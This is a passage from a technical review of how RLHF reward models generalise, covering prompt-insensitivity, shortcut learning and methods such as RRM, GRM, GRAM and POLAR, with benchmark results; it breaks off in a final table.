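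Accuracy fell surprisingly little under the extreme shifts. A reward model based on LLaMA-30B and trained only on Python programming problems ranked 84% of answers to US history questions correctly. Clymer and colleagues divided this by the best accuracy they got after training on history questions, about 97%, to account for the limits of the language model's ability, which gives 87%.

On the probes, reward models failed in ways a person would find absurd. One model, trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions, often preferred a response that broke an instruction if the prompt offered $100 for breaking it. Others preferred the correct answer when the prompt asked for a wrong one, or chose answers that repeated common human misconceptions. Lack of ability doesn't explain these failures, because average accuracy was 94% when Clymer and colleagues trained models directly on the test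 tasks of the 15 shifts they chose as a hard benchmark.

Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, may help explain how accuracy changes across these shifts. A simple rule that needs no preference training is to always pick the response that the language model finds less surprising after the prompt. The reward models' accuracy across shifts had a correlation of 0.7 with the accuracy of this rule. The reward models also agreed with the rule more often (70% of test examples) than with the correct label (66%).

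A preference for expected text could explain how the same reward models did well on extreme shifts and badly on probes. A history question has many wrong answers and few right ones, so the right answer is usually less surprising. A reward model that favours expected text can therefore generalise from Python to history without having learned to check whether a response follows the instruction. When a prompt offers money for disobedience or asks for a false answer, the response that follows the instruction may be more surprising, and the reward model then picks the other one.

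Clymer and colleagues doubted that the reward models had simply learned low perplexity as a shortcut. If they had, models trained on data where the shortcut works better should later have shared more of its mistakes, but the correlation was weak (0.2). Another possible explanation is that preference training picks up traits common in internet text, such as sounding helpful and agreeable, and that these traits tend to go with low perplexity. The evidence for this is also weak. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but not, on average, on the probes.

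The perplexity in these tests measures how expected a response is given the prompt, or p(y given x). The reward models' choices partly followed this quantity, and it was associated with many of their mistakes, even though the loss had no term for it. Adding such a term could make the problem worse. The result isn't evidence against modelling p(x), because p(x) is the same for both responses in a pair.

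The reward models in this testbed were also early ones, and language models wrote many of the examples, usually with one clearly good response and one clearly bad. The failure rates may therefore be out of date. The distinction between the two kinds of shift is still useful, because a reward model can be highly accurate on a very different subject without having learned the intended rule.

### Two explanations for a small prompt effect

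If a reward model's rankings hardly change when the prompt changes, the model may handle both prompts as the same request, or it may score each response with little use of the prompt. For example, a model that ignored the prompt would have lost no accuracy when LeVine and colleagues translated the prompts.

The results on their translated prompts fit both explanations. The random prompts are more informative because they contain no request to recognize. Any remaining accuracy must have come from the responses and the fact that the task was always summarization. At least part of that reward model's apparent robustness therefore came from not relying on the prompt.

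Newer reward models do react to prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that paraphrasing a prompt accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variance in seven models' scores, whereas pairing responses with the wrong prompts clearly lowered the scores. This doesn't establish that the prompt affects how the models rank responses, because a wrong prompt could lower every response's score by the same amount.

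For their RMGAP benchmark, Zhou and Li worded every prompt in three ways and counted how often a model ranked the four responses in exactly the same order for all three. A model that ignored the prompt would do so 100% of the time. The most accurate explicit model ranked 70% of pairs correctly but gave the same order only 58% of the time. Two implicit models were about as consistent, at 56% and 59%, but ranked only 54% and 55% of pairs correctly, little better than guessing.

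Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has interpreted the request correctly. The measure is strict, because it counts a failure even when two responses with nearly equal scores swap ranks. Even so, irrelevant differences in wording affected the best explicit model, which also missed three in ten of the differences that should have affected it.

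## Whether reward models take the prompt into account

A reward model can do well in training while largely ignoring the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss on a preference pair falls whenever the reward gap r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) grows. In most datasets, a given pair of responses appears with only one prompt, so the data contain no second prompt under which the same preference would be wrong. The model can therefore widen the gap using features of the responses alone.

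Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of photosynthesis for a child, and people prefer a simple answer to a technical one. The rules "simple answers are better" and "simple answers are better for children" both fit this comparison. Comparing the same two answers for a botany student would distinguish the rules, but few datasets include such a comparison.

Training pushes the network somewhat toward using the prompt, because similar responses can occur under different kinds of prompt. In the earlier length example, a scorer given only length lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.55 on the first mix of prompts, and one also given the prompt type lowers it to 0.36. But a large network can use far more than length. If details of the individual responses are enough to rank most training pairs, little loss remains for the network to reduce by using the prompt.

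### Swapping and deleting the prompt

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether QRM-Llama3-8B, an explicit reward model, takes the prompt into account, using two of the datasets it was trained on. They kept each pair of responses and replaced the prompt with others from the same dataset. The gaps between the two responses' rewards stayed centred near their original values. If the model scored one answer about photosynthesis 3 points above another, it would typically still score it about 3 points higher when the prompt asked for a chili recipe.

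That result is not always a mistake. A garbled answer is worse than a fluent one whatever the prompt, and when neither response relates to the prompt, it is unclear what the gap should be. The result is harmful when both responses could answer the new prompt but the preference between them should reverse, as with the botany student's prompt. Random swaps rarely produce such a prompt.

The result is compatible with Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's finding that wrong prompts lower reward models' scores. For example, rewards of 5 and 3 could fall to 1 and −1, which would leave the gap between them at 2.

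In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered the questions given to reward models for mathematics, which learn to predict whether a solution is correct rather than which of two solutions people prefer. Deleting the question changed the scores least, pairing the solution with a different question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

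They also used one of these reward models to pick the best of 16 solutions from a language model. Without this selection, the language model's accuracy averaged 64.4% over four sets of problems. Selection raised this to 66.5% when the reward model was given the question and to 66.1% when it wasn't, so most of the small gain remained without the question.

Deleting the question has little effect, probably because solutions usually repeat its numbers and aim. The large effect of changing the numbers shows that these models do compare the solution with the question when there is one. Every candidate solution also attempted the right question, so the reward model never had to reject an answer to a different one. Ignoring the prompt does little harm as long as the policy stays on topic.

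### Splitting the reward gap

To measure how much of a preference depends on the prompt, Mao and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of a prompt-free reward and a prompt-related reward. They apply this split to the gap between two responses' rewards rather than to each reward, because only the gap affects the predicted preference.

Averaging a response's reward over many prompts can give a misleading estimate of the prompt-free part when a few prompts have extreme rewards. Suppose one response gets a reward of 1,000,000 on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while another gets 0 on those prompts and 1 on the rest. The averages are 1,000 and 0.999, although the second response is better on 99.9% of prompts. The averages can also differ because of prompt offsets if the two responses tend to follow different prompts.

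They therefore average preference probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1. Their derivation uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It requires that preferences based on the prompt-related part carry no information about which response the reward model prefers on average over prompts. Subject to this, those preferences should be as varied as possible. Mao and colleagues prove that a split satisfies both requirements if the prompt-related part favours each response equally on average. Writing Δr(x) for the full reward gap under prompt x, and d for the prompt-free gap, the condition is

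average over x of σ(Δr(x) − d) = 1/2.

Suppose two prompts are equally likely for a pair of responses, with reward gaps of 3 and −1. Then d = 1, because subtracting 1 leaves prompt-related gaps of 2 and −2, and σ(2) and σ(−2) average 1/2. If the gap were 3 under both prompts, d would be 3 and the prompt-related gaps would be zero.

The average falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search can find the right value without a second reward model. If all rewards lie between −5 and 5, the search covers values of d from −10 to 10. In the example with gaps of 3 and −1, it first tries 0, where the average is 0.61, so d must be higher. At 5 the average is 0.06, so d must be lower. The search then tries 2.5 and 1.25, which are also too high, and closes in on 1.

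### Where the prompt distribution enters

The average over x is the point at which this method uses the prompt distribution. Each prompt should count in proportion to how likely it is to be the one behind the two responses, which by Bayes' rule is

p(x given y⁺, y⁻) = p(x) × p(y⁺, y⁻ given x) / p(y⁺, y⁻).

Mao and colleagues sample prompts from the dataset, which accounts for the prompt probability p(x) because common prompts come up more often. They then weight each sampled prompt by the probability of the two responses given that prompt. If a language model they have access to wrote the responses, they can calculate that probability by multiplying the model's token probabilities.

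The weights make a large difference. If the pair's own prompt is the one with a gap of 3, increasing its weight from 50% to 80% raises d from 1 to 2.52, so only 0.48 of that gap counts as prompt-related.

With long responses, exact weights could make the split almost useless. Suppose every token of two 100-token responses is half as probable under another prompt as under the original one. The other prompt's weight is then smaller by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Nearly all the weight falls on the original prompt, so the whole gap counts as prompt-free.

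Response probabilities are often unavailable for public datasets, so Mao and colleagues use fixed weights for them. They choose a weight for the original prompt and divide the rest equally among the other sampled prompts. Their experiments on public data therefore did not estimate how well each prompt explains the responses, and the prompt distribution affected them only through the sampling.

### Training on pairs that need the prompt

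At each step, Mao and colleagues update the network only on pairs whose prompt-free gap is below a moving threshold. They return the others to the dataset, where each can be considered again a limited number of times. If the gap is large and favours the preferred response, the model would choose that response under almost any prompt, so more training on the pair may only strengthen a shortcut. If the gap favours the rejected response, the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and the network has to weaken it or use the prompt.

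They first tried this on data with a deliberate length bias, in which people preferred the longer response in 80% of pairs. On RewardBench, a reward model with 1 billion parameters averaged, over three runs each, 50.6% after ordinary training and 55.8% after training with selection. Accuracy on chat rose from 78.0% to 86.8%. On the hard chat questions it rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%, still far below guessing. Selection therefore weakened the bias but did not produce a good reward model.

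In another test, they copied half of the pairs in a dataset, added a sentence to each copied prompt and reversed the preference. For instance, if people had preferred the longer response, the added sentence was a request for the shortest possible one. A model that used the prompts could learn both preferences. With ordinary training, the copies lowered average accuracy from 52.0% to 46.4%, and selection raised it to 51.6%. But selection mostly favoured the original pairs, so part of the recovery may come from training less on the reversed copies.

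A simpler way to make a reward model use the prompt is to add training comparisons that can't be judged from the responses alone. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) do this with responses to other prompts. They describe the problem in causal terms, as a failure to separate "contextual signals" from "context-free artifacts" such as length. They label a response to the given prompt as better than a random response to another prompt, even if the random one is longer or better formatted. They label other added comparisons as ties. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found comparisons with random responses effective.

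Mao and colleagues used RRM as a baseline. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy for two base models and two training sets. SHP is a public collection of human preferences, and the mixed data are 300,000 pairs from several sources.

| Base model and training data | Ordinary training | RRM | Selection by prompt-free gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, mixed data | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B, mixed data | 66% | 70% | 75% |
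| Llama 3 8B, SHP | 63% | 67% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, SHP | 55% | 58% | 64% |

The gains are consistent and much larger than the variation between runs. They also carried over to best-of-n sampling. When the Llama model trained on SHP picked the best of 32 responses, the length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 35.8% with ordinary training, 41.1% with RRM and 44.7% with selection.

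It is less certain that the prompt-free gap caused the improvement. Choosing pairs by their total reward gap would also concentrate training on difficult examples, and the experiments do not include that comparison. The baselines were also weak compared with Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter model, which scored about 93% on RewardBench, so the method might add less to a reward model trained on better data.

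Neither method requires the developer to know which shortcut to look for. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* instead reduces the mutual information between rewards and attributes chosen in advance, such as length, flattery and format. This can remove a known bias, but it does not directly teach the network what the prompt asks for.

### Predicting the prompt from the response

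*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) directly measures how well a response fits its prompt. If a response addresses its prompt, it should be possible to infer roughly what the prompt was from the response.

They run each response through a language model and a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a text by a small number of active features, here 192 out of many thousands. A linear decoder then predicts the prompt's embedding e(x) from these features u(y). Its squared error is

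s(x, y) = ‖L u(y) + b − e(x)‖²,

where L and b are learned. A low error means that the response fits the prompt well.

The decoder learns from 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them written by different language models. The responses to a prompt share its subject but vary in style, so style helps little in predicting the prompt. Lu and colleagues prove that the decoder largely filters out style if style is independent of what the prompt asks for. In real text, this independence holds only roughly, because a request for a limerick, for example, determines much of the answer's style.

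In a test of the decoder, a language model rewrote 300 preferred responses to be longer or more flattering without changing the facts. The decoder gave the original a lower error than the rewrite 87.7% of the time. Training on four responses per prompt helped. A decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one response each did so only 83.3% of the time.

The decoder gave the preferred response a lower error than the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that the error adds information that the preference labels lack. It also means the error can't replace those labels, because two answers can both reveal that the user asked about tacos even if one of them is wrong.

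The error enters the reward model's training through an extra term in the loss on a preference pair:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k [s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)]),

where k sets the strength of the term. If the preferred response fits the prompt better, the term in square brackets is negative and the network has to learn a larger reward gap to compensate. If a network could fit this loss perfectly, its reward would be the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward minus k × s(x, y). Suppose the ordinary gap is 1, and k × s is 0.5 for the preferred response and 1.5 for the rejected one. The new gap is 1 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the predicted preference rises from 73% to 88%. The reward no longer estimates only what people would choose, because it includes a bonus for fitting the prompt.

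In practice, the term may work more like a filter on the training data. In one example, a response about tacos had an error of 0.7713 and its flattering rewrite had an error of 0.7767. The larger of the two reward models used k = 64,000, so if errors in the training data are on the same scale, a difference of 0.001 changes the quantity inside σ by 64. Pairs in which the preferred response fits the prompt slightly worse then have almost no loss, so the network hardly learns from them. Like selection by prompt-free gap, this changes which comparisons shape the reward.

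The table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models based on Gemma 2 9B. The last row counts every pair equally.

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | With the decoder's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.37% | 97.21% | 94.69% |
| Hard chat | 63.37% | 67.98% | 68.86% |
| Safety | 89.73% | 80.95% | 88.24% |
| Reasoning | 82.88% | 91.40% | 89.87% |
| All pairs | 83.22% | 85.93% | 86.83% |

Most of the overall gain came from reasoning. Lu and colleagues chose k by its results on the same benchmark, so the 3.6-point gain may be somewhat overstated. With a quarter of the final k, accuracy was 85.63%. With a smaller, 2-billion-parameter model, RRM did better overall, at 75.51% against 74.54%. In best-of-8 selection, using the decoder's error raised the length-corrected win rate only from 48.31% to 49.94%.

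Lu and colleagues ran another test that shows the effect of the extra term more directly, comparing long answers that stayed on topic with long answers that drifted slightly. In one example, an answer about why the Kardashians are famous drifted into how social media has changed celebrity. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model scored the on-topic answer higher in 50.0% of pairs, and the new model did so in 64.2%. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs, but an ordinary reward model that cannot detect mild drift clearly isn't making full use of the prompt.

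### Refusals look off-topic

Using the decoder's error to reward responses that fit the prompt has a serious drawback when the right response is to refuse. "I can't help with that" could follow thousands of different harmful requests, so the decoder can't reconstruct the original one, whereas detailed instructions for picking a lock reveal the request almost perfectly. The reward therefore favours the harmful answer.

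Lu and colleagues deal with this by switching off the extra term when the preferred response has a much higher error than the rejected one, as a refusal often does. Their threshold of 0.005 affected about 7% of the training pairs. For the 2-billion-parameter model, safety accuracy was 83.24% with ordinary training and 79.05% with the extra term and this threshold. With a threshold of 1, which should rarely switch the term off, safety accuracy fell to 65.68%, and accuracy over all pairs fell to 66.83%, below the 72.46% of ordinary training.

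RRM also lowered safety accuracy in these experiments, by about 9 points for the larger model and 14 for the smaller. But Mao and colleagues found that it raised safety accuracy from 67% to 75% for Llama 3 8B. The results may differ because Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM to the Bradley-Terry loss, which has no label for ties. So the problem with refusals may depend on how a method encourages relevance.

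As Lu and colleagues mention, another weakness is that a response can be closely related to the prompt and still be false. Reward models have to treat fit with the prompt as one consideration among several and still rely on human preferences to determine whether an answer is accurate or safe.

### Changing what the prompt asks for

Swapped prompts usually make both responses irrelevant. RMGAP, the benchmark by Zhou and Li, avoids this by changing the prompt so that all the responses stay on topic but a different one becomes the best. Each task has four responses that vary in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each of these attributes has five levels, and any two responses differ by at least eight levels in total. Language models checked the quality of the responses, and answers to mathematics and coding tasks also had to be correct, so the responses should differ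 mainly in style.

The best explicit reward model scored 70.0% on pairs, the same as a scorer that followed the prompt 40% of the time and guessed otherwise. It scored 49.2% on choosing the best of four, which corresponds to following the prompt 32% of the time. At the other extreme, the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored 50.0% on pairs and 25.2% on the best of four, about what it would score without access to the prompt.

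Larger language models did not solve the problem. Qwen3-235B, a general model with 235 billion parameters, ranked all four responses at once. It picked the best one 49.3% of the time, the highest score, and ranked 69.8% of pairs correctly. But it gave the same order for all three wordings of a prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the best explicit model. Zhou and Li also shuffled the responses before each Qwen3-235B ranking, so some of this inconsistency may come from the responses' positions rather than the prompt's wording.

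The best explicit model ranked 73% of pairs correctly on both chat and safety tasks, but only 66% on reasoning tasks, perhaps because a correct proof or program leaves less room for style. The benchmark has no human score for comparison, so it is unclear how close to 100% a reward model could get.

### Fit with a prompt and frequency of a prompt

These results support training reward models to use the link between a prompt and a response. That is different from learning how common prompts are, as Bayes' rule shows for the quantity that the decoder roughly estimates:

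log p(x given y) = log p(x) + log p(y given x) − log p(y).

Two responses to the same prompt have the same log p(x), so the prompt's own frequency cancels when they are compared. The comparison depends only on how much more probable each response is after this prompt than in general. In the earlier example, "Paris" follows the question about the capital of France 90% of the time and makes up 0.3% of all responses, so it is 300 times as probable after the question. If "I don't know" follows the question 1% of the time and makes up 2% of all responses, it is half as probable after the question as in general. By this measure, "Paris" fits the prompt 600 times better.

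The prompt distribution still matters indirectly, because p(y) is an average over all prompts. If every user asked about France, it would be hard to tell from the response "Paris" which question it answered. Mao and colleagues' prompt-free gap depends on other prompts in the same way. A change in the mix of prompts could therefore change which preferences count as prompt-free, and a developer might need to recalculate them. But both methods get the information they need from a sample of prompts, which every preference dataset already contains. Neither method trains a network to estimate p(x) or produces a reward model that can identify whether a prompt is rare.

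A joint model would also contain p(y given x), so it could measure how well a response fits the prompt, but an ordinary language model can compute p(y given x) as well. Storing log p(x) in the offset would not change any ranking in RMGAP.

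## Whether learning to generate text makes a better scorer

A reward model can often rank its training pairs from a few features of the responses, and the preference loss does little to make it learn more. A language model trained to generate text has to predict every word, including words that don't affect those features. If this training made it a better scorer, developers would have a reason to model part of the data distribution, even though how common a prompt is doesn't help to rank the responses to it.

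### Two kinds of classifier

A discriminative classifier directly learns p(k given x), the probability of label k for input x. A generative classifier learns p(x given k), which describes the inputs that carry each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(k given x) = p(x given k) × p(k) / p(x).

The denominator is the same for every label, so the classifier picks the label with the largest numerator. A preference-only reward model is discriminative. It takes a prompt with two responses, and the label marks the preferred one.

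*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reviews a long debate over whether generative or discriminative classifiers are better. The debate's best-known result comes from Ng and Jordan (2001), who compared naive Bayes, a generative method, with logistic regression, a discriminative one. Naive Bayes learned faster, but logistic regression had a lower error once it had enough data.

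Suppose a spam filter looks for the words "winner" and "prize", which always appear together and are each five times as common in spam as in other mail. Naive Bayes treats words as independent within each class, so it counts the same evidence twice and multiplies the odds of spam by 25 instead of 5. If half of all mail is spam, it gives a message with both words a 96% chance of being spam, when the correct figure is 83%. Logistic regression can find weights for the two words that add up to the right total, but it has to fit all the weights together, which takes more data than counting words.

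Kasa and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine text datasets with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained each network from scratch, using from 128 examples to the full dataset. With one layer, all the methods performed close to chance when there were few examples, and only the discriminative classifier improved with more. With 12 layers, two generative classifiers beat the discriminative one when there were few examples, but their lead shrank as the number of examples grew. When there were many examples, the best classifier was a network that learned to fill in missing words and treated the label as one more missing word.

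Model size may matter because a joint model has to learn both p(x) and p(k given x), and a small network may not have the capacity for both.

### Generative classifiers and shortcuts

The best evidence that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts comes from outside reward modelling. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained a small language model on online comments, each beginning with a token for its label. To classify a new comment, they put each label's token in front of it and chose the label that made the comment most probable. If a comment has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ after the "toxic" token and 10⁻⁶² after the "not toxic" one, and both labels are equally common, the comment is 100 times as likely to be toxic as not under the model.

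For images they used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. They added random noise to an image many times, measured the model's error in removing it when given each label, and chose the label with the smallest average error.

They tested the method on five benchmarks with known shortcuts or changes of setting. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a classifier can do well in training by recognizing the background. In CelebA, the classifier must say whether a person's hair is blond, and because the data contain very few blond men, being a man is a good clue that a person isn't blond. CivilComments, the only text benchmark, asks whether a comment is toxic, and a classifier can go wrong by relying on which group the comment mentions.

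In the table, the "hard" columns give accuracy on the group where each classifier did worst. For Camelyon, a set of tissue images, they give accuracy on images from a hospital not in the training data. For FMoW, a set of satellite images, they give accuracy on the region where the classifier did worst in a later period.

| Benchmark | Usual test, standard training | Usual test, generative | Hard test, standard training | Hard test, generative |
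|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did better on all five hard tests. It also beat three methods designed to counter shortcuts, although the best of them came within 0.5 points on CelebA. Li and colleagues chose all settings by accuracy on familiar data, so no method was tuned to the shift in the test data. Larger discriminative image models still did worse than the generative classifier.

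On the text benchmark, however, the improvement came with a 10.8-point drop in accuracy on the usual test, or 108 more mistakes per 1,000 comments. A developer would accept that drop in a reward model only if the shortcuts were causing serious problems.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to what happens after a classifier finds a shortcut. Once a discriminative classifier gives the right label a probability of 99%, its loss on that example is only 0.01, so the example hardly changes the network. A generative classifier still has to predict the rest of the text. On CivilComments, they measured how strongly each example influenced the network's parameters during training. In the discriminative model, this influence soon vanished for examples that fit the shortcut and later weakened for the others. In the generative model, it was similar for both groups and grew slightly over time.

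They also ran a test directly relevant to joint modelling, to see whether predicting text gives a network better features regardless of whether the prediction depends on the label. They moved the label token from the start of each comment to the end, without changing the network's design or number of parameters. The network then learned p(x) from the words and p(k given x) from the final token.

| What the network learned | Usual test | Worst group |
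|---|---|---|
| p(k given x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(k given x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x given k) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning p(x) as well made almost no difference. The second network had to predict every word, but it could still use a shortcut to choose the label. Only the third had to score each label by how well it accounted for the words. This is evidence that learning a density over inputs does not remove shortcuts from a discriminative scorer. But the networks were small and started from random parameters, whereas a reward model starts as a language model that has already learned to predict text.

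A classifier that avoids shortcuts may still handle damaged text poorly. Kasa and colleagues removed random words until a classifier's score fell by 10%. For a 12-layer discriminative classifier, this meant removing 51.1% of the words, compared with 37.8% for a generative one that predicts words from left to right, as Li and colleagues' does. The figure was 54.4% for a generative classifier based on diffusion, so the result depends on the type of generative model.

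### When the generative approach wins

To find out when each approach is better, Li and colleagues used artificial data with labels of +1 and −1. A core feature equaled the label plus normally distributed noise, a spurious feature had the same sign as the label 90% of the time, and another 1,024 features were pure noise. They compared logistic regression, which is discriminative, with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a normal distribution to each class and assumes both have the same covariance.

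If features are independent within each class, linear discriminant analysis weights each one by the difference between its class means divided by its variance. Suppose the data are unlimited, the core feature has a standard deviation of 0.15, and the spurious feature is always +1 or −1. The core feature's weight is 2 / 0.15² = 89, and the spurious feature's is 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4. With these weights, the classifier is right in practically every case, even when the spurious feature has the wrong sign.

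If the core feature's standard deviation rises to 0.6, its weight drops to 2 / 0.6² = 5.6, while the spurious feature's weight stays at 4.4. Linear discriminant analysis is still right 99.9% of the time when the spurious feature agrees with the label, but only 63% of the time when it doesn't. Logistic regression with enough data would give the spurious feature a weight of log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 and be right in 84% of those cases. Linear discriminant analysis gives the spurious feature too much weight because it treats a feature with only two values as normally distributed. Ng and Jordan identified this weakness, which more data can't correct because the assumption about the inputs is wrong.

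The simulations, which used limited data, gave similar results. At a standard deviation of 0.15, the two methods were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Linear discriminant analysis, the generative method, put almost no weight on the spurious feature after only 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression relied on that feature until it had thousands of examples. At 0.6, the generative method was worse on both ordinary and shifted data.

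The result also depends on how much the noise features vary. When they vary a lot, logistic regression overfits them, and the generative method does better on both ordinary and shifted data. When they vary little, logistic regression does better on both. In between, if the shortcut is strong enough, logistic regression does better on ordinary data and the generative method does better on shifted data, as happened on CelebA and CivilComments.

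The generative method therefore favours whichever features go with the label most consistently, and it avoids shortcuts only if the features people care about are the most consistent ones. That may not be true of preferences, because correct answers can look very different from one another and people often disagree about which response is better. If people chose longer answers more consistently than correct ones, a generative classifier might rely on length even more than a discriminative one.

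### Generating text alongside the reward

A reward model can also learn to generate text without using the text's probability as its score. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the language model's original output layer beside the new scoring layer. Both layers read the same internal features, and training minimizes

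(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss,

where α sets the balance. In its simplest form, the text loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable given the prompt. The network therefore learns p(y given x) for preferred responses. No part of the loss covers the prompt's own words, so the network doesn't learn p(x).

The scoring layer starts with random weights, which early in training can distort features that the language model learned from far more varied text. The method, called GRM, limits this damage by also training the model to keep generating good responses. Yang and colleagues derive the text loss from an adversarial setup in which a policy is trained to produce responses that the reward model overrates, though the final method relaxes the link between policy and reward that the derivation uses.

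The reward models were based on Gemma 2B and trained on comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. The table gives their accuracy on new examples from that collection and on two benchmarks from outside it, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

| Comparisons | Method | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Three reward models combined | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
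| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Three reward models combined | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

GRM improved accuracy more on HHH-Alignment than on familiar data, and on MT-Bench it did better with 40,000 comparisons than ordinary training did with 400,000. But the language model still needs to change during training. When Yang and colleagues froze it and trained only the scoring layers on 400,000 comparisons, accuracy fell to 66.4% on HHH-Alignment and 69.5% on MT-Bench. The text loss seems to work by limiting how the features change.

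They also tried DPO's loss as the text loss. With 400,000 comparisons, it did about as well as the simple version, but with 40,000 it reached only 71.6% on HHH-Alignment, barely above ordinary training. How much the text loss helps therefore depends on its form.

The benefit varied with the test as well. On RewardBench, GRM raised the average score of a Mistral 7B reward model trained on 40,000 comparisons from 68.2% to 78.4%. With Gemma 2B and 400,000 comparisons, it raised the average from 68.2% to 70.8%. Combining three reward models gave 71.0%, and label smoothing, which trains the reward model to be less confident, gave 70.6%. In a larger test with Llama 3 8B, GRM scored 87.0%, compared with 84.7% for a reward model trained on the same data without the text loss.

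### Generating text before learning preferences

GRAM, a method by Wang and colleagues, has two stages. In the first, a language model learns to write two responses to each prompt. In the second, the model reads instructions, a prompt and two responses, and predicts the token "A" or "B" to mark the better response.

Wang and colleagues call GRAM a generative reward model because it outputs a token, but its second stage is discriminative in Ng and Jordan's sense, since it learns the probability of a label given the text. To score a single response, GRAM compares it with a reference response that the language model writes. It makes the comparison in both orders and averages the two probabilities, because the order can affect the choice.

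The ablations measure what each part of the method adds. All the reward models in the table learned from comparisons in Unified-Feedback, and the percentages are averages on unfamiliar benchmarks. "Label prediction" is GRAM's second stage without the first.

| Method | RewardBench, 8B | HHH-Alignment, 8B | RewardBench, 3B | HHH-Alignment, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring layer | 74.1% | 76.0% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
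| Scoring layer with GRM's kind of text loss | 77.4% | 79.7% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| Label prediction | 80.0% | 80.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| Label prediction with label smoothing | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| GRAM | 85.1% | 85.4% | 83.6% | 81.9% |

GRAM also uses label smoothing, so the last two rows differ only in the first stage. That stage added 3.8 to 5.9 points. But GRAM trained for longer, and Wang and colleagues didn't report a control with equal training time. Replacing the scoring layer with label prediction, which doesn't involve modelling the responses, helped about as much on RewardBench.

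The second row is a partial replication of GRM. The text loss helped the larger model on both benchmarks but hurt the smaller one on both. We would expect this from Kasa and colleagues' argument about capacity, but Yang and colleagues had good results with a 2-billion-parameter model, so size can't be the whole explanation.

Another experiment tested whether the first stage needs text from the setting where the reward model will be used. Each version of GRAM learned from 100,000 unlabelled response pairs and then from 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries.

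| Unlabelled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General, with some summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Training on unlabelled text from the right domain gave a result 7.3 points higher than training on unrelated text. This is good evidence for adapting a reward model to new kinds of text before collecting many comparisons. It doesn't show that the model should estimate how common prompts are, because the loss covered only the responses. The prompts and responses also changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

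### Telling language models apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, replace text generation with a different task that also needs no human labels. Their method, POLAR, takes two responses to a prompt from one language model and a third response from another. The reward model reads the prompt, a reference response and a candidate, and gives a higher score when the reference and the candidate come from the same language model. If a₁ and a₂ come from one model and b from another, the loss is

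−log σ(r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b)).

POLAR therefore learns how language models differ in p(y | x). It doesn't learn to generate responses, and it doesn't need to model how common the prompt is, because all three responses answer the same one.

Human judgements come in at a second stage, where people rank three responses. With the best one as its reference, the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. During policy training, the reward model scores each response by comparing it with a good reference answer.

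On STEM questions, the POLAR model with 7 billion parameters chose the response people preferred 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward model. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the first stage, because the other reward models hadn't learned to use a reference answer. Dou and colleagues tested those models with and without the reference answer and kept the better result. Versions of POLAR without the first stage remained competitive in predicting preferences.

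The first stage made a clearer difference when Dou and colleagues used the reward models to train a policy, InternLM3-8B. The table gives the policy's average score on 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| No first stage and no reference answers | 57.60 | 59.73 |
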